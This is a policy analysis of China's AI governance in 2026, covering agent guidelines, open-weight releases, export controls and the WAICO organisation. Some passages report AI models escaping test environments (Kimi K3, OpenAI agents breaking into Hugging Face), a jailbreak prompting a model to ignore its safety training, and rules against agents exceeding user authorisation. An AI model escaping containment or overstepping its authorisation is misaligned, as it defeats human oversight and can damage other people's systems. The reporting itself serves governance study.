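On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks largely by themselves. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the three agencies mention discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents in a passage on technical foundations, where they call for better development tools, including software that detects abnormal behaviour. According to The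 Straits Times, the guidelines require developers to improve their ability to do these four things, but the text is softer, setting the industry a task without saying what any one company has to demonstrate before it releases an agent.

The passage on decisions comes closer to imposing a firm duty. It calls for a clear distinction between decisions that only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may take alone. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and the final say over them, and agents must not exceed what their users authorised. The agencies also want behavioural rules built into agents, and suggest using blockchain records to trace what agents did in important settings.

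The agencies list "loss of operational control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning, privacy leaks and software flaws. In response, they ask for research into security testing and say they will "explore" an evaluation system. Elsewhere they call for early warning of risks and for human reviewers who work with automated tools to block harmful actions.

Agents in sensitive sectors face the strictest rules. Regulators will decide which uses to permit there and can require filing, testing and product recalls. This is the most demanding part of the document because a recall would cost a company money. For entertainment and office work, companies mostly assess themselves. Regulators are supposed to consider an agent's potential impact as well as its setting, but the document's examples all concern settings, so an extremely capable agent sold for office work could easily fall under the lighter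 rules.

Geopolitechs explains why many Chinese experts are comfortable with this approach. American researchers worry that an agent might get round its limits and acquire money or computing power. Chinese experts often reply that these scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access and switch it off.

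This is sensible advice for anyone running an agent, but it works only if the limits hold. According to Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*, the American firm Frontier Security said in August 2026 that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got out of a closed environment for cybersecurity tests. Models from American companies had recently done similar things.

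### What is binding

Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls the agent guidelines "high-level opinions", and most of them will not affect companies until more detailed rules follow. Other measures vary widely in how binding they are. The table includes the new export rules, which are relevant to open-weight models.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main subject |
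|---|---|---|
| Filing and content security assessment | Binding before public launch | What a model produces for users |
| Ethics review | Trial rules, issued April 2026 | Effects on health, safety and public opinion |
| Agent guidelines | Official policy, with few direct duties so far | Agents' permissions and conduct |
| TC260's safety frameworks | Voluntary | Many risks, including loss of control |
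| Safety assessment by an outside body | Voluntary | Whatever the developer commissions |
| Registration of certain technology exports | Binding since 16 October 2026 | Transfers of technology abroad |
| Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft; consultation closed 15 November | Leading models, agents and computing clusters |
| General AI law | Under study | Not settled |

The two binding measures concern content and exports, not loss of control.

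A general AI law could change this. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research on broader legislation, The Straits Times reported. The State Council also called for faster progress in its legislative plan for 2026. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a policy briefing, summarises the plan as seeking a law for the "healthy development" of AI and others on subjects such as data, computing power, algorithms and supply chains. The listed subjects do not include dangerous capabilities, though a law on algorithms or cybersecurity could cover them.

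### What developers have promised

Some Chinese companies have promised more than the law requires. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer in the first group to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a domestic set of commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised safety teams, testing and more openness about risks, but did not specify a point at which they would stop developing or deploying a model. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai has since published a framework for managing severe risks, with help from Concordia AI.

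In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind a C. Zhipu and DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba Cloud a D−, but Meta and xAI also got a D, so the main gap was between three leading Western companies and everyone else. None of the eight companies got better than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and grades strictly. Its reviewers rely heavily on what companies publish, which disadvantages firms that do safety work without writing it up.

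Safeguards vary among Chinese companies too. In Neo Research's tests, a three-year-old trick, prompting a model to ignore its safety training, worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on models from Alibaba and Moonshot.

### The dispute over open weights

Chinese developers usually release their strongest models as open weights, and the state encourages this. The law firm HSF Kramer says the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025 promotes an open-source ecosystem. In Shanghai, Xi called on governments to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing".

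Part of the official case for open models is that a university or small company that could never afford to train one can run it on its own machines without a foreign supplier's permission. Supporters such as Fu Ying add that outsiders can inspect an open model for flaws. But inspection is limited because, as IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* notes, open models do not reveal the data and training logic that produced them. An inspector can study how a model behaves without learning why it behaves that way.

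Inspection and access have already helped in one serious incident of the kind that safety researchers fear. In July 2026, agents that had escaped from OpenAI, a closed American laboratory, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to The Straits Times, Hugging Face said it investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

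The objection, which Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin endorsed in London, is that nobody can take the weights back. A company that runs a model as a service can fix it, refuse a customer or switch it off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer no longer controls the model, and Baker McKenzie's *A shifting AI policy landscape* points out that bad actors can remove its safeguards. The strength of the original safeguards may therefore matter less than it seems, but Kimi K3's were not strong to begin with. The British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI found in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the safeguards did not prevent the model from attempting offensive cyber operations.

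Open release is also hard to reconcile with what Chinese regulators ask for at home. They want circuit breakers, early warning, and people who can block an agent and recover from what it did. These measures all depend on an operator who answers to the regulator. When someone abroad runs a modified copy, neither Moonshot nor the CAC can apply them. That person may keep the copy under human control, but Beijing cannot ensure this.

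Open release costs Chinese companies potential revenue, and Schaefer observes that closed models become more tempting as training costs rise. Giving the weights away therefore lends some support to Beijing's talk of AI as a public good, although it also wins foreign users. It is evidence of a willingness to share AI's benefits and, if anything, evidence against a fear of catastrophe.

### How near the frontier Chinese models are

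This objection matters more as the models improve, because a weak model adds little to what criminals can already do. Until the summer of 2026, American officials took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes the shock when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general ranking by the evaluator Arena, and it cost 40 percent less.

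The lag was longer in hacking, one of the most dangerous abilities. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's finding that leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

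By 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, also from Moonshot. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it trailed the best publicly available closed model by about three months on general benchmark scores. American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is greater. But anyone who wants a model without its safeguards now has to wait only months after an American company releases a comparable one with filters.

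### Limits on the most advanced models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing might limit overseas access to some of its best AI models. Officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss the limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* found no published regulation at that stage. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

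Rebecca Arcesati wrote in the DigiChina collection that the motive was unclear, and that officials might be genuinely worried about alignment or increasingly afraid that technology and know-how would leak abroad. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) offered a third explanation, that Beijing had seen Washington work with American companies to control the release of dangerous tools such as Anthropic's Mythos and wanted the same power.

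The draft that followed on 16 October helps somewhat in choosing between these. In it, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The main targets are top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents (DIGITIMES, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, and mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The government also cited the need to keep AI "under human control", ChinaTechNews reported in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

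The exemptions are more informative than these statements. They let foreigners keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A government worried about safety could accept this because the developer can still watch for abuse and cut off users. A government worried about losing know-how could also accept it, because customers of an online service never receive the model's weights.

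Open-weight releases are a better test of motive. The ministries offered them simplified licensing, which ChinaTechNews describes as automatic. Yet the ministries also proposed to control methods of training large models, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Those methods are of little use to someone planning a cyberattack, who needs the weights, but much more useful to a rival laboratory that wants to build the next model. Controlling methods more strictly than weights therefore looks more like protection of know-how than fear of catastrophe, although officials could still refuse a licence for a model with the malware abilities they described.

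Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on 16 October. Within about a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the process for open release and overseas licensing. MiniMax's registration included some models it had not yet released. Officials are unlikely to have spent long testing those models for dangerous abilities. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that an account linked to the state broadcaster said companies could continue selling their products "as usual". The founder of a Chinese start-up told 财联社 that uncertainty about the rules had made companies cautious abroad, and that he expected the clearer procedure to help them expand.

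The final controls could be stricter, and a ban on releasing the next Kimi model's weights would be expensive enough to change this assessment. So far Beijing has been more willing to accept commercial losses over who owns AI than over the release of models. In April 2026 its investment security office blocked the sale of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, to a foreign buyer and ordered the parties to undo the deal.

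## The World AI Cooperation Organization and its mandate on risk

A government that feared a shared catastrophe might prefer limits that other countries also accepted, with an international body to check compliance, to restraining its own developers alone. Since July 2026 China has been able to propose such limits in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which has 38 founding members, a seat in Shanghai and the stated aim of promoting safe AI. But its founders have announced no power to inspect a laboratory, stop a dangerous model or punish a member, and most of its planned work concerns training, technology and industry.

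### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 in his opening speech at WAIC. He called on countries to coordinate on the development and security of AI, according to a news report reproduced in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration*. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said the body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government. At the same conference, Geoffrey Hinton supported an international consortium to deal with emerging risks, and Ma's guidelines could have been a modest start on something similar.

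Preparations then went ahead mainly as development diplomacy. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, links their faster pace to an effort by China and Zambia to promote AI capacity building at UN headquarters in New York. In June 2026, foreign minister Wang Yi said that the work was speeding up and that all parties were welcome to join (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*).

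Wang and representatives of 28 other states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Eight more states signed at the end of the month. The ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names five of them, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. The table follows the list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which counts Russia as part of Asia.

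| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| The Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
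| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

None of these 37 states belongs to the G7 or the European Union. India, which has voted against China's slogan at the UN, is also absent, as are South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which all have serious AI ambitions. Many governments came to Shanghai that week without signing. The conference drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Thailand's prime minister spoke there, but Thailand is not among the 37.

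On 6 November the standing committee of China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. The published decision is a single sentence and attaches no conditions. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first country to ratify, according to the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. He said there were 38 founding members, one more than in SESEC's list, but did not name the additional member.

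Guo also described the organisation as still in preparation (筹建) and mentioned no head, budget or date for a first meeting. SESEC had likewise described the leadership and governance as unfinished. Treaties of this kind normally need several ratifications before they take effect, so the agreement was probably not yet in force in early November. WAICO can therefore be judged only on its design and its founders' stated aims.

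### A council that could do more

SESEC reports that, under the agreement, a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state can apply to join the organisation, and the Council may grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation. The Council may also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups.

This is an ordinary structure for an international organisation, and it leaves some room for work on dangerous AI. The Council could create a working group on testing models, or on sharing warnings about incidents, without negotiating a new treaty. It could invite the United States to observe that group. Companies fit neither category of observer, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not observe it, although such firms know more than most governments about how the strongest models behave.

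Much would depend on the Council's voting rules, which SESEC's account omits. If each member had a veto, China could block any inspection of its laboratories. If a majority were enough, states without advanced models could in theory impose conditions on China, the only member whose developers are close to the frontier. In practice they would hesitate to do this to the country that proposed the organisation, hosts it and trains their officials.

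### What the organisation is for

According to the foreign ministry's summary of the agreement, WAICO exists to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction for the benefit of all humanity". Xi had used the same three adjectives at APEC the previous November. The sentence describes humanity as the beneficiary of AI and doesn't mention any danger to people.

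SESEC's longer summary contains six separate purposes, three of them general aims and three of them priorities for work.

| Purpose | Kind | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Close the global digital and AI divide | Aim | Capacity building |
| Create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development | Aim | Access to technology |
| Mitigate risks and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI | Aim | Safety |
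| Exchange policies, train people and do joint research | Priority | Capacity building |
| Match supply with demand, apply AI in industry and build open-source ecosystems together | Priority | Industry |
| Help the UN carry out its digital and development goals | Priority | Support for the UN |

Two of the six purposes concern capacity building, and one each concerns access, industry, the UN and safety. But safety is not one of the three priorities, on which the Secretariat will presumably spend its time and money. The technical and ethical guidelines that Ma promised in 2025 are not a priority either, though the policy exchanges could produce some.

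RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the new organization's objectives in a similar order. International cooperation and access to AI technology come first, and safe, ethical and trustworthy AI comes later.

The safety clause uses the standard vocabulary of UN documents. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which was mostly about sustainable development. Governments use these adjectives for privacy, bias and reliability at least as often as for anything that could kill large numbers of people. The clause would allow WAICO to work on loss of control but does not require it to.

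The second aim, a non-discriminatory environment, can also be interpreted in more than one way. For a country such as Zambia it could mean access to computing power at a fair price, while for Beijing it could mean an end to American export controls. The clause gives Chinese officials a treaty text to cite. It could also conflict with safety policy, because a rule that justifiably denied the most dangerous models to governments without adequate safeguards would still be discriminatory.

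### The programme announced in Shanghai

Xi said at the conference that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, Caixin Global reports. He said it would also set up centres for applying AI with regional groupings including ASEAN, the African Union and the Arab League, and supply 30 countries with Mazu, an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather.

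These offers are useful but fairly small. A thousand places a year, spread over the roughly 130 countries that call themselves developing at the UN, is seven or eight people per country. Mazu could save many lives and is the most concrete safety measure in the package, but it protects people from storms rather than from risks posed by AI.

On 17 July, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and other departments issued a cooperation plan covering eight areas. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) names five: data, computing power, open-source development, applications and digital talent. The report mentions safety in describing the open-source ecosystem that countries are to build together, which should be "secure" and "well-governed".

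The same commission and the foreign ministry met the signatories that day to discuss global governance, industrial cooperation and how to set up WAICO, according to the Chinese news digest 每日新闻摘录 (*世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开*, 2026). The choice of hosts is a small clue to Beijing's intentions for WAICO, because it left out the CAC, whose standards committee wrote China's most explicit guidance on loss of control.

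Other governments seem to largely share China's priorities for WAICO, rather than having them imposed. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said that governance must cover everything from semiconductors to ethics, and he offered to host a regional office. Thailand's leader was worried about criminals who use AI for fraud and human trafficking. Caixin does not report any of them raising the risk of people losing control of AI. Governments that can't yet get good models will understandably put access first.

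### Could it stop a dangerous system?

Scientists who want an international body for AI often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has checked since the late 1950s that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In August 2025 the UN created two weaker bodies for AI, neither of which deals with military uses. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess evidence and publish an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others to discuss the subject.

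| Power | WAICO | IAEA | UN panel and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits | None announced | Writes safety standards; a separate treaty restricts who may have nuclear weapons | None |
| Inspect and verify | None announced | Yes, under agreements with each state | None |
| Investigate incidents | None announced | Receives notice of accidents and can send experts | The panel can assess evidence |
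| Sanction | None announced | Can suspend a member's privileges and report it to the UN Security Council | None |
| United States a member | No | Yes | Open to all UN members |

The entries for WAICO rely on summaries of the agreement by the foreign ministry and SESEC, which may omit clauses. But a power to inspect AI laboratories would be the first of its kind in the world, so Chinese diplomats would very likely have mentioned it. Russia would also probably not have signed an agreement that included it.

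WAICO is therefore much closer in these powers to the UN's two bodies than to the IAEA. Its one advantage over the UN bodies is a permanent secretariat that could run projects. But nobody in its announced structure is responsible, as the UN panel's members are, for reporting what the evidence shows about AI's risks as well as its benefits.

The IAEA's history is also the best reason not to dismiss an organisation for starting with development. The agency grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and its founders wanted to spread civilian nuclear technology as well as prevent its misuse. Inspections were limited at first and became widespread only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, most states renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspectors, partly in return for access to peaceful technology.

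WAICO could offer a similar bargain, though nobody has proposed it. In exchange for Chinese models, training and computing power, members might agree to test systems before using them and to report serious incidents. This access would give poorer states a reason to comply. Such a bargain is less likely at WAICO than it was at the IAEA, whose founders wrote inspection into its statute from the start and whose members included both the United States and the Soviet Union.

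Under the nuclear model, the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily and at sites they choose, so the strictest checks fall on countries without nuclear weapons. This flaw matters even more for AI. An AI agency designed the same way would inspect data centres in countries such as Kenya but not the main Chinese and American laboratories, where the danger that worries safety researchers would most likely start.

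Accident reporting would be easier to copy. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments agreed on a convention that obliges states to tell the IAEA and their neighbours about a nuclear accident whose effects could cross a border. A similar duty for AI would not require anyone to open a laboratory to foreigners. It would also fit the calls for information sharing and early warning in the Action Plan and Xi's Shanghai speech. If Beijing is serious about those calls, it could easily show it by proposing such a duty at an early Council meeting.

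Few governments are ready for anything stronger than WAICO. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, did not recommend an AI agency with enforcement powers, but held that one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated. No international body has such powers over AI, so it would be unfair to blame WAICO alone for lacking them. But China could write the first draft of this agreement largely as it liked, and it evidently did not make enforcement powers a selling point.

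### A seat for states left out elsewhere

Supporters of WAICO argue that it gives a voice to countries that have had almost none, and they rarely claim that it will prevent a catastrophe. In *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance*, published on a Chinese state website, the Pakistani columnist Muhammad (2026) says that unilateral governance is giving way to something more representative.

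The complaint that developing countries have been largely left out of international AI governance is justified. Of the 37 states on SESEC's list, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya joined the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. SESEC describes WAICO as a counterpart for developing countries to the Global Partnership on AI, which is linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. A few members, such as Brazil and Senegal, belong to both, but for most of the others WAICO is the first AI body in which they can vote or at least take part in decisions.

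Guterres's support gave WAICO considerable prestige. He told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He went further in a meeting with Wang Yi, saying the UN was ready to support the organisation, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat meets UN secretary-general* (2026).

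That second remark comes from a Chinese account of a private conversation, and Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. His successor may be less warm. In the 2023 Initiative, Beijing had also asked for discussions within the UN about an institution to govern AI, but the one it later founded is outside the UN system. In his speech, Guterres warned that AI could destabilise global security, and he wanted countries to recognise one another's standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. This is closer to a safety agenda than any of WAICO's three priorities.

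Capacity building can make the world safer. A ministry with no AI specialists can't tell whether a model is safe to connect to a power grid, and it may not notice when an autonomous agent starts damaging its networks. Any future global agreement would need people in dozens of capitals who could test models and report what they found. If even a few hundred of the 5,000 training places went to such people, WAICO's members would be better prepared. That depends on what the courses teach, since a course on using chatbots in agriculture would not help much with safety.

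### Chinese standards by default

Critics worry more that WAICO may quietly spread Chinese rules and standards than that it will do too little. SESEC compares it to China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme and asks whether members will make rules together or simply adopt Chinese ones. Most members have limited technology of their own. If China trains their officials, supplies the models and pairs their ministries with Chinese companies, Chinese technical standards will be the ones their engineers know and their equipment supports, even if members never vote to adopt them.

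SESEC promotes European standards in China, so it has a stake in the matter, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. Europe and the United States have spread their own standards in much the same way for decades.

Adopting Chinese standards by default might not be so bad for managing catastrophic risk, however. Many members have no rules on advanced AI, and one that adopted TC260's framework would have considered loss of control more than most countries have. But the framework is voluntary, while China's rules on content are binding. Members that copied Chinese practice would therefore get well-developed tools for managing online speech but only advice on dangerous capabilities.

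The size of the organisation is a weaker argument than either side claims. A Chinese exchange centre cited by SESEC estimates that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of population is closer to 40 percent, or roughly 3.3 billion of 8.2 billion people, and China alone accounts for more than two fifths of that. WAICO's membership includes both autocracies and countries that hold competitive elections. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Belarus and Cuba among the founders, but Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Kenya, which hold competitive elections, also joined.

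### A shared threat without the United States

An organisation or treaty can reduce a common danger without including every country. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and both were useful before then. But both already included the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest nuclear arsenals. WAICO includes China but not the United States, the other leading AI power and the one with the strongest models. How much the absence of the United States matters depends on where the danger comes from.

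WAICO could not prevent an American laboratory from losing control of its most capable system, because it could not inspect the system, test it or delay its release. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that such accidents can reach other people's computers. At best, WAICO's members could warn one another and protect their own networks. A safety body with only Western members would have the same weakness, since it could not inspect the systems of Moonshot or DeepSeek.

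WAICO is better placed to address the risk from dangerous open-weight models, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and its members include China and many of the countries where people will use them. Members could agree on tests that a model must pass before anyone releases its weights, and China could apply them without US cooperation. This would do a lot to prevent misuse by criminals and terrorists. But it would conflict with WAICO's second priority, building open-source ecosystems together, and would restrict the product that makes Chinese AI attractive to the other members.

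Data centres are a third case. A future treaty on advanced AI would probably rely on checking where the most powerful chips are and what they are being used for. Malaysia, a founding member of WAICO, has become one of Asia's main sites for data centres, so its cooperation would matter whoever led the checks. WAICO could give members practice in reporting on large computing clusters before a wider agreement exists.

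None of this would amount to managing a threat to all of humanity, which would require the United States and China to accept checks from the same institution. As a first step, WAICO's rules allow the Council to offer the United States an observer's seat, but the Trump administration would probably refuse it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The United States is therefore absent partly by choice. But China has also given a sceptical American government little reason to attend, since an observer would find a programme of training, industrial cooperation and open-source development, and no proposal for limits that would also bind China.

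## The case that the language serves competition with the United States

Chinese leaders would have good reasons to speak of humanity's fate even if none of them feared AI. China competes with the United States for customers, partners and influence over the rules, and an appeal to everyone's interests helps in all three contests. The argument that this competition explains the official language has four premises:

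1. China gains when other governments see American export controls as selfish instead of prudent.
2. It gains when developing countries build on Chinese models and adopt Chinese standards.
3. It gains when governments make the rules for AI in bodies where China has many sympathisers and Washington has few.
4. Language about all of humanity helps with each of these aims.

If the premises hold, Beijing would talk this way whether or not it feared catastrophe, so its words alone are poor evidence that it does. Concluding that Beijing is insincere would require further evidence.

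### Making chip controls look selfish

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Washington says it does this because the technology could strengthen China's military, according to Cyprus Mail's *China's Premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025). At WAIC in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang acknowledged that a shortage of chips was a major bottleneck. He also warned of AI becoming an "exclusive game" as a result of "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions". Shorter reports left out this cause, but TechCentral, a South African news site, included it in a fuller quotation.

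By saying that American controls keep a common good from humanity, Li gave every country without its own chip industry a reason to object. A complaint that the controls hurt China would interest few other governments. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu made a similar argument at the UN Security Council in September 2025, when he condemned "high fences around a small yard", a phrase taken from an American slogan for tight controls on a few technologies. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets this as a clear reference to export controls.

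China published the Action Plan three days after the White House released its own plan, whose full title, recorded in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins "Winning the Race". The contrast suited Beijing, and the timing seems to support the same reading, but the dates don't show that the Chinese plan was a response to the American one. Shanghai hosts WAIC every July, and officials could hardly have written 13 points with detailed references to UN processes in three days.

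The plan's content is better evidence. In point 2, the plan asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It doesn't mention chips, and the phrase could also cover incompatible standards. Point 5 calls for the open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources", so Beijing accepts that states may withhold some technology, as its own draft controls on AI exports also show. Washington defends its controls by arguing that advanced chips are sensitive. The two governments disagree about which technologies are sensitive enough to withhold, and appeals to humanity don't settle that.

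Such appeals have had little visible effect in Washington. According to Fudan University scholars led by Yao Xu, in the Chinese edition of a July 2026 report, the Trump administration decided to relax limits on Nvidia's H200 chip after lobbying by American companies that stood to lose billions of dollars. Beijing may get more from persuading third countries. The same scholars describe American efforts to enlist allies in restricting China's access to technology. A government that considers the controls unfair has less reason to help.

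### Chinese models as the default abroad

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks the popularity of Chinese open models gives Beijing a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning the chips, cloud services, models and applications that people use together. In her contribution to the DigiChina forum, she describes WAICO as a way of pushing developing countries onto that stack. She says Xi is betting that governments that can't afford the best American models and distrust institutions they didn't build will find a Shanghai-based alternative attractive. She adds that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been very successful, and she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes in this one.

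Much of the Action Plan could help China compete with the United States. In point 12, the Action Plan asks leading AI countries to build infrastructure with developing ones, set up joint laboratories and hold "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry", which means introducing buyers to sellers. The AI application centres that Xi promised six regional groupings in 2026 could do the same.

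According to the Fudan scholars, by February 2026 people had already downloaded Alibaba's open Qwen models from Hugging Face more than a billion times and made over 200,000 derived versions. A Ugandan team used Qwen to build Sunflower, a model that covers 31 Ugandan languages. Laos is developing a national model with a Chinese-Lao innovation centre. The scholars present these projects as international public goods. They also openly acknowledge a commercial purpose, calling the open-source ecosystem the core advantage of Chinese companies expanding abroad (企业出海的核心优势).

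They warn that a country that commits early to one technology stack becomes dependent on it, because changing later will be expensive. Most of their examples are Western platforms, but the same would be true of Chinese ones.

The degree of dependence varies by product. The Ugandan team can keep running and modifying Sunflower even if Alibaba withholds every future model, so open weights give Beijing little power to cut a user off. Cloud services give it more, because a customer who stores data and runs services there can't simply take a copy and leave. Tencent plans to invest over $150 million in Saudi Arabia, including its first cloud region in the Middle East, and Alibaba has opened a second data centre in Dubai. Schaefer's argument is therefore stronger for Chinese cloud computing and chips than for the open models that attract most of the attention.

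Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, wrote that Beijing is openly recruiting friends "not from the west, but from the far larger rest". Policymakers in Washington are likely to dismiss Xi's remarks on the diversity of civilisations, but she thinks the remarks are not aimed at them. China's offer to protect developing countries from exclusion probably means more to the many governments without a leading AI laboratory.

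Costigan also doubts that Beijing would apply its principles when they conflicted with its politics. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data, its minority languages and the traditional characters used there, partly to rely less on Chinese models. The project fits the cultural diversity in AI that Xi praised, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting it.

American officials are trying to do much the same thing. In 2025 the Trump administration made spreading American technology central to its AI policy, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The law firm Davis Polk describes planned export packages of hardware, models, software, applications and standards, meant partly to displace rival nations' products. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios announced loans for developing countries that import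 American AI, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers to help them use it.

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) also said that American AI could lead a revolution "to the benefit of all mankind". The American and Chinese governments evidently both find this language useful when they have technology to sell. Any exporter might say that its AI benefits humanity, so the same claim from Chinese officials is not evidence of fear.

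### Why a seller would mention danger

Export promotion less easily explains why Xi spoke of loss of control, because warnings about a product can put customers off. Kratsios, who also wants developing countries as customers, told them that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" would shut them out of the AI economy. If Beijing only wanted to sell models, it could have made the same argument.

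Xiaomeng Lu says a country that wants to lead must engage with the fears of others. She cites the Call for AI Red Lines, in which over 200 people, including prominent researchers and former heads of state, urged the UN in 2025 to set binding limits on AI. Chinese leaders have a growing incentive to show such people that they share these worries, particularly in markets that could affect the competition with America.

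In this account, China must talk about safety to be taken seriously as a leader. Doing so has required little of it so far, because Xi named no limit that Chinese developers would have to accept. But Lu's explanation fits some listeners better than others. The leaders who spoke in Shanghai in July 2026 mostly asked for computing power and access to models. Scientists, UN officials and perhaps European governments were the most likely to be impressed by a remark on loss of control. Costigan and Lu are therefore describing appeals to different audiences, and a single speech can contain both.

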